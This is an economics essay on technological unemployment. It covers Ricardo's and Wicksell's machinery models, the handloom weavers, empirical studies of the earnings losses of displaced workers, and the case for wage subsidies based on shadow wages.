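The lump-of-labour fallacy is the assumption that there is only so much work to do, so that every task a machine performs leaves less for people. In the hot-dog example, automation leaves as much work as before because people eat more. The entry of women into paid work is a real-world test of the assumption, which implies that they should have pushed men out of jobs or driven down everyone's pay. Alexander could find only one good paper on what happened to wages, and it showed no crash, which surprised him.

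Yudkowsky adds, much as Caplan did, that there is still plenty of useful work to do, such as cooking and cleaning for other households. Maids became rare because they found better jobs, though demand for their work remained.

All this shows that the amount of work is not fixed. It doesn't show that new work will pay at least the wage floor, or that displaced workers themselves find new jobs. Farming shrank over many generations, so much of the change could happen through children choosing a different trade from their parents.

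Horses are the usual counterexample. Alexander quotes figures showing that the United States had 20 million horses in 1915 and 4.5 million in 1959. The economy had no fixed amount of work for horses either, but nobody had a reason to keep them for work once they added less than they cost to keep. One of Alexander's readers objected that horses cannot work without human handlers, and that they lost their jobs because handlers' time had become too valuable. People can work without handlers, so the comparison may be misleading, except for workers who add less than it costs to supervise them.

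### Ricardo changes his mind

In 1819 Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he withdrew that opinion in a new chapter, "On Machinery", in the third edition of his *Principles*. Acemoglu and Johnson think events probably persuaded him. In 1817 he had rejected much the same argument when another economist, John Barton, put it to him in a letter, but from 1819 he sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief while handloom weavers were protesting about their pay.

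Ricardo imagined a capitalist who farms and manufactures necessities. The capitalist has £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to spend on wages. Each year his workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine. By the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth only £7,500, of which he consumes £2,000 as usual.

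| | Before the machine | After the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and tools | £7,000 | £7,000 |
| Machine | none | £7,500 |
| Money for wages | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Total capital | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Yearly profit | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Yearly output | £15,000 | £7,500 |

The capitalist is as rich as before and earns the same profit, but can pay far fewer people. If each worker costs £20 a year, the workforce falls from 650 to 275. Ricardo concluded that profits and rents, which he called the net produce, can stay the same or grow while total output, the gross produce, shrinks. Because employers care about the net produce but jobs depend on the gross produce, he held that the workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

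The example's numbers hold only under some unusual conditions, which Freni and Salvadori (2016) worked out in *Ricardo on Machinery*. In their main version, the economy is not growing, and the machine is useful only on land better than the worst land in use. The capitalist adopts it because it brings in extra profit at first, but landlords soon take the extra as higher rent. Employment then recovers completely if the extra rent comes to at least £8,250 a year and the landlords spend it on goods made entirely by hand. Freni and Salvadori still don't regard the harm as a freak result, because they chose strict assumptions to isolate it.

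Ricardo qualified his own argument that machinery can hurt workers. He thought that inventions usually arrive gradually and that employers mostly pay for them out of new savings, not out of existing workers' wages. Cheaper goods also make it easier to save, and he expected the extra savings to bring the demand for labour back to its old level fairly soon. He opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then move abroad and the country would lose even the jobs that remained. These passages suggest a milder view than the one Humphrey (2004) attributes to him in *Ricardo versus Wicksell on Job Losses and Technological Change*, which is that machines hurt labour permanently.

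Ricardo also described a farmer who employs a hundred men and finds that horses would be more profitable. The farmer feeds the horses with what fifty of the men used to eat, and those men have to leave. The economist Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), accepted that machinery could lower the general level of wages in only two cases. In one, workers build machines instead of making goods for other workers, as in Ricardo's main example. In the other, the machine uses up more of the goods workers live on than it produces, as a horse might.

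### Wicksell's reply

Around 1900 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell pointed out that Ricardo had not worked out what happens to wages after the first employers dismiss workers. When wages fall, the old methods, which use more labour, become profitable again, and employers who still use them hire the dismissed workers.

Wicksell illustrated this with ten estates, each with 100 labourers who earn 500 shillings a year. Each estate produces goods worth 100,000 shillings, half of which goes to the owner. One owner then discovers a method that needs only 50 labourers and produces 77,500 shillings. Output on that estate falls, but the owner now pays only 25,000 shillings in wages and keeps 52,500, which is 2,500 more than before.

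If nothing else changed, every owner would copy the first one, and total output would drop by almost a quarter. But the 50 dismissed labourers need work. Each of the other nine estates can use five more people, who add 500, 490, 480, 470 and 460 shillings in turn. Labourers have to accept lower pay to get all these jobs, so wages fall to 450 shillings everywhere. At that wage the first estate takes back the remaining five. Owners now earn 55,150 shillings with either method, so no other owner has a reason to switch.

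In the last column of the table, the figures are the same, but the law keeps the wage at 500 shillings. The new method then stays more profitable, and all ten estates adopt it.

| | Before the new method | Wages free to fall | Wage held at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estates using the new method | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Labourers in work | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Yearly wage (shillings) | 500 | 450 | 500 |
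| Total output (shillings) | 1,000,000 | 1,001,500 | 775,000 |
| Total wages (shillings) | 500,000 | 450,000 | 250,000 |
| Owners' income (shillings) | 500,000 | 551,500 | 525,000 |

Ricardo's fear comes true only in the last column. If wages can fall, everyone stays in work and output is at its maximum. But labourers are 10% poorer, and owners gain 51,500 shillings from a method that adds only 1,500 to output. Wicksell therefore agreed with Ricardo that machinery can hurt workers, but denied that it makes the country poorer.

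He also accepted that the new wage might be too low to live on. He thought it was a mistake to assume that any healthy person could live by work alone, because a society might produce enough for everybody while one more worker added very little to output. Wages could stay below subsistence indefinitely if poor relief made up the difference, as had happened in much of England around 1800.

As Acypreste and Mollo explain, Wicksell rejected a minimum wage because it could cause permanent unemployment. He wanted to let wages fall as far as competition took them and make up workers' incomes with a subsidy. In the example, the government could take 50,000 shillings from the owners and pay each labourer 50. Labourers would be back at 500 shillings, and owners would still have 501,500, slightly more than they started with. If the government instead held the wage at 500 and made the owners support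 the 500 unemployed labourers at the same level, the owners would have only 275,000.

Wicksell came to this view gradually. In an unpublished article of 1890, he had defended the compensation theory against Marx. He later returned to the subject in a manuscript that was published only in 1981, with an introduction by the economist Lars Jonung (*Introduction to "Ricardo on Machinery and the present Unemployment"*). Wicksell expected the subsidy to be temporary in most cases, because wages would recover as capital accumulated.

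### What Wicksell had to assume

The most important assumption is that workers move freely between trades. In the example, dismissed labourers walk to the next estate and start the same kind of work, but a claims clerk can't become a nurse by accepting lower pay. If people can't leave their trade, the whole fall in wages happens in that trade and can be far larger than 10%. Acypreste and Mollo think free movement was easier to assume in Wicksell's day, when work was less specialised.

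Employers using the old methods must also be able to take on more workers. In Wicksell's example the estates can, because each extra labourer adds nearly as much output as the one before. But the example leaves out supervision and every other cost of employment except the wage.

The extra output also needs buyers. Wicksell assumed that the estates could sell as much as they liked at world market prices. In a slump they couldn't, and lower wages might then reduce spending further.

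The subsidy leaves a surplus of only 1,500 shillings after everyone is compensated, so if administering it cost more than 3% of the 50,000 paid out, somebody would end up worse off than before. A better invention would leave a larger surplus. The owners in the example hold land, which can't leave the country, but Ricardo had already warned that capital can. And if the population grew, wages would fall again and the subsidy would have to rise. Wicksell therefore suggested emigration and birth control where the loss of jobs proved lasting.

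### The handloom weavers

Britain's handloom weavers are a good historical test, because little prevented their pay from falling. They had no legal right to bargain collectively, and Parliament did not respond to their complaints about wages. Acemoglu and Johnson report that average weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. A weaver's weekly income could buy, on average, 281 pounds of basic food such as flour, potatoes or meat around 1800, but only 103 pounds by 1818–1825. These figures come partly from inquiries the weavers had asked for, so they may be somewhat exaggerated, but witnesses with no sympathy for the weavers described the same collapse.

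Their jobs did not disappear nearly as fast. The number of handloom weavers rose to 240,000 in 1820 and was still between 200,000 and 250,000 in the early 1830s. Lower pay kept handlooms in use alongside power looms, as Wicksell's theory predicts. Judged by employment alone, the market would have seemed to be working well.

The theory fails because it assumes that workers can move freely between trades, which was not a safe assumption even in the nineteenth century. Factory workers in the cotton industry earned 124 pence a week in 1820, a quarter more than handloom weavers. If weavers could have moved easily, enough of them would have done so to close the gap, but it kept widening. The historian David Landes put this down to obstinacy, since weavers valued their independence and disliked factory discipline. That may be part of it, but there were also too few factory jobs. Cotton factories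 employed only 36,000 more people in 1820 than in 1806, and even if handloom weavers had taken all of those jobs, most weavers would still have been at their looms. Lack of skill can hardly have been the main obstacle to simple factory work, since weaving was also easy to learn.

Weavers also responded to lower pay by working more. They reportedly worked four days a week in the good years before 1800, and by the 1830s perhaps fourteen to sixteen hours a day, six days a week. In the 1890 article, Wicksell suggested that people might accept lower wages and work less, leaving more work for others. But people with no savings and a family to feed can't respond to a pay cut by working less. The extra cloth the weavers produced probably pushed its price down further.

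How much of this was due to machines is less clear than the usual account suggests. Most of the fall in pay came before 1820, when Britain had about 14,000 power looms and many times that number of handloom weavers. Early power looms were barely faster than handlooms. The high pay of the 1780s and 1790s had attracted thousands of people to a trade that anyone could enter cheaply, and competition among them must also have lowered pay. The power loom's effect was clearer after 1820. By the mid-1820s it was up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000 of them.

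Restoring weavers' 1806 pay through Wicksell's subsidy would have been expensive. In 1820 the government would have had to give each weaver 141 pence a week, or about £7.3 million a year for all 240,000. Britain's cotton exports were worth £18.7 million in the mid-1810s. Raising weavers' pay only to that of factory workers would have cost about £1.3 million a year. The cost of making up people's incomes therefore depends heavily on whether the subsidy restores their old pay or brings them up to what others earn now.

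Pay across the economy did eventually rise, but Acemoglu and Johnson find little growth in real wages elsewhere before the 1820s or 1830s. They quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues, who reckon that wages took longer than an average working life to catch up with productivity. The eventual rise therefore came too late to be much help to someone who took up weaving in 1800.

### Obstacles other than machines

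Yudkowsky attributed lasting unemployment after 2008 to a problem with rehiring, not to automation. Automation had not suddenly sped up that year, and the recession began in the financial system. In earlier recessions, jobs had come back once total spending recovered, but this time American spending had passed its old level and many of the jobs were still missing. He concluded that the same problem would make it hard for people to find new work whether they had lost their jobs to machines, trade or a slump.

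Licensing was one suspected obstacle to finding new work. A displaced worker might be able to cut hair or drive a taxi but not afford the licence. Another was the withdrawal of benefits as people earn more. Yudkowsky had seen estimates that low-income families lost 70% or more of each extra dollar to taxes and reduced benefits. If someone will take a job only if it leaves them $6 an hour better off, their reservation wage is $6 when they keep all their pay, but $20 when they lose 70% of it. One of Alexander's readers described a former schoolmate whose mental illness responded well to medication and who could probably have held a job. He stayed at home because he might have lost the free treatment that made him able to work.

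Employers also worry about lawsuits and about being stuck with someone unsuitable. If one recruit in twenty costs the firm $20,000 through such problems, the average recruit costs an extra $1,000. Spread over 1,000 hours of work, that adds $1 an hour to the cost of employing someone, which is enough to make a barely viable job non-viable.

Weak spending was another cause of job losses. Australia's central bank kept total spending growing steadily, and employment there did not fall. Germany had twice as many robots per person as the United States, but its unemployment rate fell from 11% to 5% between 2006 and 2012, after labour market reforms.

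Yudkowsky offered these as suggestions more than findings, and admitted to knowing less about macroeconomics than about AI. Unemployment among Americans without a high-school diploma later fell while automation continued, which gives some support to the general argument. Licensing and the withdrawal of benefits also remained, so weak spending seems to explain the earlier high unemployment better than regulation does. Regulation may still matter to someone whose old job is gone for good and who needs to enter a new trade.

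Alexander reviewed the employment statistics a few years after Yudkowsky's essay and found no unexplained rise in unemployment or in the number of people outside the labour force. He concentrated on people between 25 and 55, most of whom are past school age and not yet retired. One reader thought that this age range hid the problem, because children and old people also worked in earlier centuries, and machines might have put them out of work before anyone called it education or retirement. Alexander doubted that shorter working lives should count as technological unemployment. He was less sure about pay, and said he wished he could better explain why wages had stagnated. That leaves a large gap, because displacement can lower pay while employment looks healthy, as the case of the handloom weavers shows.

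Neither writer treated the past as proof of what advanced AI will do. Yudkowsky cited a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers at first raise wages by making people more productive in the jobs they keep. Once machines can do most of those jobs, wages fall as fast as the price of computers. Yudkowsky thought mass unemployment of this kind was unlikely, but only because he expected AI to improve itself far beyond human ability before it could gradually displace people.

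Local conditions can also differ from the national figures. Alexander acknowledged that parts of the Rust Belt, the old manufacturing region of the American Midwest and Northeast, were in terrible condition even though the national statistics looked normal. He suggested that improvements elsewhere might be offsetting their decline. Wicksell assumed that people could move to where the jobs were, but another reader pointed out that Americans had become less likely to move between states and that the median home in San Francisco cost more than $1 million. A laid-off factory worker from Ohio might well be employable there but unable to afford housing.

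## What displaced workers lose

Workers who lose a job to automation may find another and still be poorer for years. A subsidy would have to make up that loss, so the size of the loss affects how much a government might pay and whom it should pay.

### How researchers measure the loss

Comparing someone's pay before and after a layoff is misleading, because the pay would probably have changed anyway. Suppose a machinist earning $40,000 a year loses the job and is earning $33,000 five years later. The loss looks like $7,000. But if similar machinists who kept their jobs went from $40,000 to $44,000 over the same years, the real loss is $11,000, or 25% of what the machinist could have expected to earn. In general,

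loss from displacement = change in pay of similar workers who kept their jobs − change in pay of displaced workers

The hard part is finding workers who are similar. An employer that dismisses a few people may choose the least productive, who might have fallen behind anyway. Many researchers therefore study plant closures and mass layoffs, in which so many people lose their jobs at once that individual performance matters less. They also focus on people with several years at the firm, who would probably have stayed.

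Even a careful comparison of displaced workers with those who kept their jobs misses some effects. When a large factory closes, pay may fall across the town, so neighbours who kept their jobs also lose and the comparison understates the damage. If new technology raises pay in other occupations, the comparison overstates the damage, because part of the gap is other people's gain. The comparison also leaves out people who would have joined the firm but never got the chance.

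### Mass layoffs

The best-known estimate comes from Pennsylvania in the early 1980s. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) combined workers' earnings histories with data on their employers. It found that long-serving workers who left struggling firms lost an average of 25% of their yearly earnings in the long term. Their earnings began to fall before they left, so a comparison with their last year in the old job would miss part of the loss. The size of the loss varied little by age or sex.

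For someone who would have earned $40,000, a 25% loss is $10,000 a year, or about $5 for every hour of a full-time job. In Pennsylvania, the people who lost their jobs took a much larger pay cut than the 10% that competition spread across every labourer in Wicksell's example. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, by the same three economists, reported that losses were larger around Pittsburgh and in other places where employment was shrinking, for people with many years at their old firm, and for those whose industry was in decline.

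Later layoffs have had similar effects. Five years after losing their jobs in the 2008 recession, workers in Washington State were still earning 16% less than comparable workers who had stayed employed. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, in *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses*, found that the main reason was hourly pay, which fell immediately and recovered slowly if at all.

Only 11% of that drop came from workers leaving employers that pay more than others for the same work. Lachowska and colleagues think most of it occurred because the workers' skills were useful only in the old job, or because they had been unusually well matched with their old employer. If so, these workers produce less in their new jobs, and a subsidy could restore their income but not the lost output.

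Job loss can also shorten lives. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009) matched the earnings records of Pennsylvania men to national death records for 1980 to 2006. Among long-serving men, death rates in the year after displacement were 50–100% higher than expected. The excess shrank quickly but was still 10–15% twenty years later. If it lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier on average. The absolute risk in any one year was small, since doubling a death rate of, say, three in a thousand would raise it to six.

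This is fairly strong evidence that job loss itself caused the harm, because men who lost more income also had larger increases in mortality, and the dismissal of unhealthy workers did not explain the results. But the men had lost steady jobs during a severe industrial slump, in a country where many people get health insurance through their employer. The effect could be much smaller where an occupation shrinks gradually or where health care does not depend on a job.

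### How much of the loss is due to technology

Many workers in these studies lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to machines. Technology can still make their losses worse, because employers may want different skills by the time these workers look for work. Braxton and Taska (2023) estimate in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss.

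Braxton and Taska used online job advertisements to measure how much more often employers in each occupation asked for computer or software skills in 2017 than in 2007. They compared these figures with a survey of displaced American workers. Earnings fell most for workers displaced from the occupations where demand for these skills had grown most, and the extra loss fell on those who moved to a different occupation.

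Suppose some drafters lose their jobs just as employers begin to require new design software. Those who can use it find another drafting job, at higher pay. The others have to take worse-paid work for which their old skills are enough. Average pay among the displaced drafters falls if

share who switch occupation × their pay cut > share who stay × their pay rise

If workers who switch jobs lose 30% of their pay and those who stay gain 10%, average pay falls once more than a quarter have to switch.

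The 45% figure estimates the share of losses caused by outdated skills, not by machines taking jobs. According to Braxton and Taska's online appendix, occupations with fast-growing software requirements were on average neither shrinking nor expanding, and their pay rose faster than pay elsewhere. They employed more graduates and involved more mental work. Software requirements grew least in fields such as transport and food preparation. The estimate therefore mostly reflects losses among people who are better educated than cashiers or cleaners.

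### When an employer automates

*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) measures automation more directly, using what Dutch firms report spending on it. This spending covers services from outside suppliers, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. Many firms spend little in most years and a lot in one. The paper counts a firm as automating when this spending, as a share of its other costs, reaches at least three times its usual level.

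Firms that automate tend to grow faster than firms that don't, so comparing their workers would be misleading. Bessen and colleagues instead compared workers at firms that were automating with similar workers at firms that automated at least five years later.

Bessen and colleagues found that when a firm automated, workers who had been there for at least three years lost a total of 9% of one year's pay over the next five years. In a 2020 draft of the study, the total was 10%, or about €4,000, and the annual loss rose from 1% of a year's pay in the year of automation to 3% in the fifth year. By then, 12.5% of those still at the firm were leaving each year, against 8.8% in the comparison group. Over the five years, workers spent about 13 extra days without a job, and state benefits replaced only 15% of the lost pay. Some workers also retired early.

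Daily pay for those in work hardly changed, so most of the loss came from days without work. However, that average includes everyone who stayed at the firm, so those who left may have taken a pay cut. Recent recruits had no measurable loss, perhaps because they had fewer skills tied to the old way of working, or because the firm had hired them with the new system in mind. Workers also did not lose out when firms invested heavily in computers, which suggests that the harm is specific to automation.

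### When an occupation declines slowly

An occupation can also shrink without mass layoffs if employers stop replacing people who leave. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) studied how working in a shrinking occupation affected Swedish workers' careers. They classed an occupation as declining if American employment in it had fallen by more than 25% since the mid-1980s. They used American figures because these were more detailed and, unlike Swedish figures, were not directly tied to the Swedish earnings being studied. The declining occupations included typists, seamstresses and assemblers of metal products, and employed 13% of Swedish workers in 1985.

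Edin and colleagues followed a group of Swedes from 1985, when they were 25 to 36 years old, until 2013. Those who started in declining occupations earned about 5% less over the period than people of the same age, sex, education, county and initial pay, and worked about six months less. Compared with people in similar occupations and industries, they lost about 2% of their earnings and two months of work. Edin and colleagues regard these figures as upper limits, since technology probably raised pay in other occupations.

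These percentages cover most of a career, so the average worker lost a total of between 1 and 2.2 times their initial annual pay. The loss built up gradually, but faster during the recessions of the 1990s and late 2000s.

The lowest-paid third of workers in each declining occupation fared much worse, losing 8–11% of their earnings and more than a year of work. Edin and colleagues suggest that this is because changing jobs takes time, and more capable people find new work faster. If people could change jobs freely, the best typists would lose most instead, because an excellent typist may be only an average cashier, while a poor typist gives up little by switching.

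Sweden's strong unions and public retraining may have kept losses down. But the researchers' estimates for the United States, which are less precise, show similarly modest average losses.

Automation can affect people already in a job very differently from those who would have entered it later, as it did with American telephone operators. In the early twentieth century, connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the American network. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), compared cities that made the change at different times.

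Most of the operators' jobs disappeared, but young women who reached working age afterwards were as likely to have a job as those before them. Growth in office work and in lower-paid services, such as restaurants, made up for the lost jobs. Ten years later, however, former operators were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in a lower-paid occupation or not working at all. Many had changed their surname when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees to link their census records.

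Young women could aim for a different job from the start, without having to give one up as existing operators did. This makes the recent fall in hiring of young people for office jobs exposed to AI slightly less worrying, but only if other work grows as it did in the 1920s and 1930s.

### Sudden and gradual losses compared

Mass layoffs look far more harmful than automation or slow decline, but the averages cover different groups of people.

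| Event | People included in the average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mass layoffs, Pennsylvania | Long-serving workers who left | 25% of pay a year, even after five years |
| Automation at Dutch firms | All workers with at least three years at the firm, including those who stayed | 9% of one year's pay over five years |
| Declining occupations, Sweden | Everyone aged 25–36 in the occupation, including those never laid off | 2–5% of pay over 28 years |

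If a tenth of the Dutch workers had suffered the entire loss, each would have lost 90% of a year's pay. Someone who loses 25% a year for five years loses 125% of a year's pay. The harm to each person who loses a job may therefore differ much less than the figures in the table do.

A slow decline in jobs probably hurts fewer people than a mass layoff. Employers can shrink the workforce through retirement and by hiring less, and workers have time to leave before they lose their jobs. A mass layoff also puts many people with similar skills on the same local job market at once.

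Low earners do badly in both the Swedish study, which compares them with others in their occupation, and the Dutch draft, which compares them with others of their age. The published Dutch study also finds larger losses among older and middle-educated workers and at smaller firms, but age made little difference in Pennsylvania. Job tenure may matter more than age, because long service builds up skills that other employers don't value.

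AI may displace a different group. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) rated 356 occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing their jobs. They found that workers in many of the occupations most exposed to AI are relatively well placed to find new work, but that some groups are both exposed and poorly placed to adapt. Their index measures capacity to adjust, not losses that have already occurred.

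### Leaving the labour force

Studies of individual workers cannot easily show what happens to later generations. Jaimovich, Saporta-Eksten and colleagues (2020), in *The Macroeconomics of Automation*, therefore tracked types of people rather than individuals. They trained a computer program on American survey data from 1984 to 1989 to predict someone's occupation from age, education, sex and race. They applied it to later surveys to find people who would probably not have had professional or managerial jobs in the 1980s.

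Among men of this type, the share in routine jobs fell from 67% in 1989 to 57% in 2017. Over the same period, the share neither working nor looking for work rose from 17% to 24%, and the share in low-paid service jobs such as cleaning rose from 11% to 15%. Almost none moved up into professional work. A similar shift began among women around 2001.

The unemployment rate for these men was 6% in both years because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. For the same reason, the later fall in unemployment among people without a diploma is less reassuring for Caplan's side.

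One weakness of this comparison is that the men who remained in the group may have been more disadvantaged, because it shrank from 65% to 52% of men as education spread. Jaimovich and colleagues checked this by comparing young men with similar scores on an ability test. Routine work fell by about as much, but the men who would once have done it were split about evenly between low-paid service work and no work. In the first comparison, two-thirds were out of the labour force.

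### What transfers and retraining might do

Jaimovich and colleagues also built a model of the economy in which the price of automation equipment falls by about two-thirds, as the price of computing and communications equipment did between 1989 and 2017. Output rises by more than 10%, but people who stay in routine jobs become worse off by the equivalent of a 6.5% cut in their spending. For those who leave the labour force, the loss is equivalent to a 4% cut. Highly skilled workers gain the equivalent of a 23% increase, partly because the model assumes they own all the firms.

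The researchers then tested five policies. Three are cash transfers worth the same amount per recipient, about $420 a month in 2017, and one is a tax cut that costs about as much per worker. Higher taxes on highly skilled workers' pay cover any extra cost. The table compares each policy with the economy after automation.

| Policy | Output | Low-skilled people outside the labour force | Welfare of routine workers | Welfare of low-paid service workers | Welfare of highly skilled workers |
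|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | +1.0% | −2.2 points | +1.2% | −3.3% | +2.0% |
| Higher unemployment benefit | −0.1% | −2.2 points | +1.8% | +2.4% | +0.1% |
| Basic income | −10.4% | +5.8 points | +6.2% | +7.4% | −21.9% |
| Payments to people outside the labour force | −10.0% | +15.1 points | +3.5% | +3.2% | −23.0% |
| No income tax on low-skilled workers | +0.3% | −5.2 points | +10.1% | +10.8% | −5.0% |

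In the model, retraining prepares people outside the labour force for low-paid service work. Participants who find such work gain about 9%, but they compete with people already in those jobs, whose pay falls. Retraining is also free in the model. Jaimovich and colleagues calculate that it would pay for itself only if it cost less per participant than about a third of national output per head.

The tax cut is best for low-skilled people in work and more than offsets routine workers' losses. Only people with jobs receive it, so it works much like a wage subsidy and draws people back into the labour force. People who stay out of the labour force get nothing from it, but a basic income or direct payments would raise their welfare by about 34%.

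In the model, basic income reduces output mainly because of the tax that pays for it. The tax rate on highly skilled workers rises from about 27% to 62%, so they work less. That makes low-skilled workers less productive, and some of them give up on work. In a simpler version of the model that leaves out the cost, basic income makes looking for work more attractive, because people with some income can hold out for better pay.

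The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of tax. The model also contains a tax on profits that does not discourage investment, because firms can deduct what they invest. The researchers kept its rate fixed in every policy test, but funding part of the basic income with that tax would probably have reduced output less.

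## Why a government might pay to keep people in work

The simplest way for a government to help displaced workers is to give them money. A subsidy that depends on having a job is less direct and needs its own justification. The main economic justification is that employers sometimes end jobs that are worth more to society than they cost it.

### The shadow wage

An employer deciding whether to keep a worker looks at the wage. But the wage is only a payment from one member of society to another. The shadow wage measures what society gives up by keeping the worker in that job. If a dismissed worker would soon find an equally good job, the two are about equal, and the employer's decision is sound. If many people want work at the going wage and can't find it, the shadow wage is below the wage, and employers cut jobs that are worth keeping.

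The supermarket cashier's job fell $5 an hour short of the $12 wage floor once a machine could do the work for $9. Suppose that without the job the cashier would do housework worth $4 an hour. Keeping the cashier saves $9 of machine time and uses $2 of other resources and $4 of the cashier's time, so society is $3 an hour better off. The shop still buys the machine, because the cashier costs it $14 an hour.

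*Efficient Programs to Support Businesses During and After Lockdowns* (Philippon, 2020) models a slump in which too many firms close if wages stay at their old level, but only the right ones close if wages drop to the shadow wage. Blanchard, Philippon and colleagues nevertheless think wages should not fall far in a slump, for the same reason that governments pay unemployment benefits. A subsidy cuts the employer's cost without cutting the worker's pay, which is what Wicksell wanted too.

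Blanchard and colleagues also work out how large the subsidy should be, starting from their rule for which firms are worth keeping open. When a firm is in temporary trouble, society should keep a job there if

output − shadow wage + cost of starting again > 0

The employer keeps it if

output − wage + subsidy > 0

The employer leaves out the cost of starting again because, in the model, someone else opens the replacement. The two conditions match if the subsidy equals the wage minus the shadow wage, plus the cost of starting again. If the trouble is permanent, the last term disappears. Since a government rarely knows which kind of trouble it is facing, it should use the odds:

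subsidy = wage − shadow wage + (chance that the trouble is temporary × cost of starting again)

Suppose a waiter in a pandemic has a wage of $12 and a shadow wage of $4, and reopening the restaurant later would cost $6 for each hour of work lost in the meantime. If there is an even chance of recovery, the right subsidy is $11 an hour, which is the $8 gap between the two wages plus half the $6 reopening cost. The cashier's old job will not come back, so the right subsidy for it is at most $8.

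This formula does not include the output of the particular job. An $8 subsidy saves the cashier's job, which is $5 short. If the machine cost only $5 an hour, the job would be $9 short and the subsidy would not save it. The job should then close, because keeping it would use $6 of resources to save $5. The government can therefore set one rate and leave employers to work out which jobs are worth keeping. As machines get cheaper, the subsidised jobs end without an official having to decide when.

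### Would displaced workers be idle?

With automation, the whole efficiency case rests on the shadow wage, and so on what displaced workers would do without the subsidy. Some would find other work and some would not, so the shadow wage is an average:

shadow wage = chance of other work × value of that work + chance of no work × value of time at home

If other jobs are worth $12 an hour after overheads and a quarter of displaced cashiers would get one, the shadow wage is $6 an hour and the largest justifiable subsidy is also $6. If half would get one, the largest justifiable subsidy falls to $4. The cashier's job is $5 short, so in that case it should close.

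Evidence on displaced workers supports a subsidy to keep them in their old jobs for some but probably not for most. Long-serving workers at the Dutch firms that automated were rarely idle, so their shadow wage must have been close to what they could produce elsewhere. Even a Pennsylvania steelworker who takes a large pay cut is still producing something in the new job, and society would lose it if a subsidy kept that person at the old one. The case is stronger for the American men who would once have done routine work, because a growing share of them has left the labour force.

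Where jobs are scarce, a worker's chance of finding another job can also overstate what society gives up by keeping them in the old one. If ten people in a town want its only vacancy, a dismissed cashier who gets it takes a job that someone else would have filled, so society gives up very little by leaving the cashier at the till. The shadow wage therefore depends on how many people in the area are looking for work as well as on how employable each of them is.

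### The cost to the budget

A subsidy can be good for society and still cost the government money. Suppose the government pays $5 an hour to keep cashiers in work, and an unemployed cashier would receive benefits worth $6 an hour. The government saves $1 on each cashier who would have been unemployed, but wastes $5 on each one who would have found work anyway. The subsidy pays for itself only if

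$6 × share who would have been unemployed > $5

which means that fewer than one in six of the cashiers would have found work anyway. The next table applies both tests to the cashiers, using the same values as before.

| Cashiers who would have found other work | Effect on society, per subsidised hour | Effect on the budget, per subsidised hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$3.00 | +$1.00 |
| 1 in 6 | +$1.67 | $0.00 |
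| 1 in 4 | +$1.00 | −$0.50 |
| 3 in 8 | $0.00 | −$1.25 |
| 1 in 2 | −$1.00 | −$2.00 |

If between one in six and three in eight of the workers would otherwise have found work, the subsidy makes society better off at the taxpayer's expense. Whether it is worth paying depends on how much harm the extra taxes do. If one in four would have found work, the government has to raise 50 cents for each $1 of gain, which is worthwhile unless the tax is very damaging.

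Working cashiers also pay tax. If each pays $1 an hour, the subsidy breaks even at two in seven instead of one in six. Blanchard and colleagues relied on this kind of saving when they proposed subsidising wages in sectors hit hard by the pandemic, such as hotels and restaurants. A subsidy of 30% would have cost between 0.8% and 1.9% of GDP before savings. They expected the final cost to be small, and possibly negative if the money went mainly to jobs that would otherwise have disappeared.

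A government will find it much harder to break even if it subsidises everyone. If a chain has 100 cashiers and 20 are about to lose their jobs to the $9 machine, paying $8 an hour for all 100 costs $800 an hour, while paying $5 an hour for the 20 at risk would save the same jobs for $100. Philippon shows that a uniform subsidy would lead firms to make the right decisions but would cost far more than necessary, because it also goes to firms that would have carried on without it. He cites an estimate by Gourinchas and colleagues, for small and medium-sized firms in 17 countries during the pandemic, that support aimed narrowly at firms at risk would cost about 0.5% of GDP, compared with 1.82% for untargeted subsidies.

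Philippon also considers taxing firms that close, which would discourage closures as well as a subsidy would and cost the government nothing. But the owner of a failed café has probably already lost most of their savings, and Philippon suspects this is why no government has such a tax.

### Insurance, compensation and skills

There are other arguments for paying to keep people in work, which don't all depend on the shadow wage.

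One reason is that losing a job to a machine is bad luck, and people can't insure themselves against it. Someone who trains as a machinist at 18 can't know what machines will do when they are 45. A private insurer would attract mostly people who expected to lose their jobs, and when a new machine spread, everyone in the trade would claim at once. A government can share the loss among all taxpayers. However, this is an argument for insuring workers, not for subsidising their jobs. Unemployment benefits cover the same bad luck without giving anyone a reason to stay in a job that is no longer viable, and they also help people whose employers close despite a subsidy.

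Another argument is that the people who gain from automation should compensate those who lose. When a supermarket replaces a cashier with a machine, shoppers get cheaper groceries and the owners get higher profits, but the cashier loses a job. If the gains exceed the losses, the winners can make up the loss and still be better off. Critics reply that governments don't compensate people for most changes in the market. A café owner gets nothing when a better café opens next door, and it isn't obvious why a cashier replaced by a machine deserves more than one whose customers moved away. Even if society does owe compensation for the loss, a subsidy that requires a job would give nothing to the cashiers who lose the most, those who never work again.

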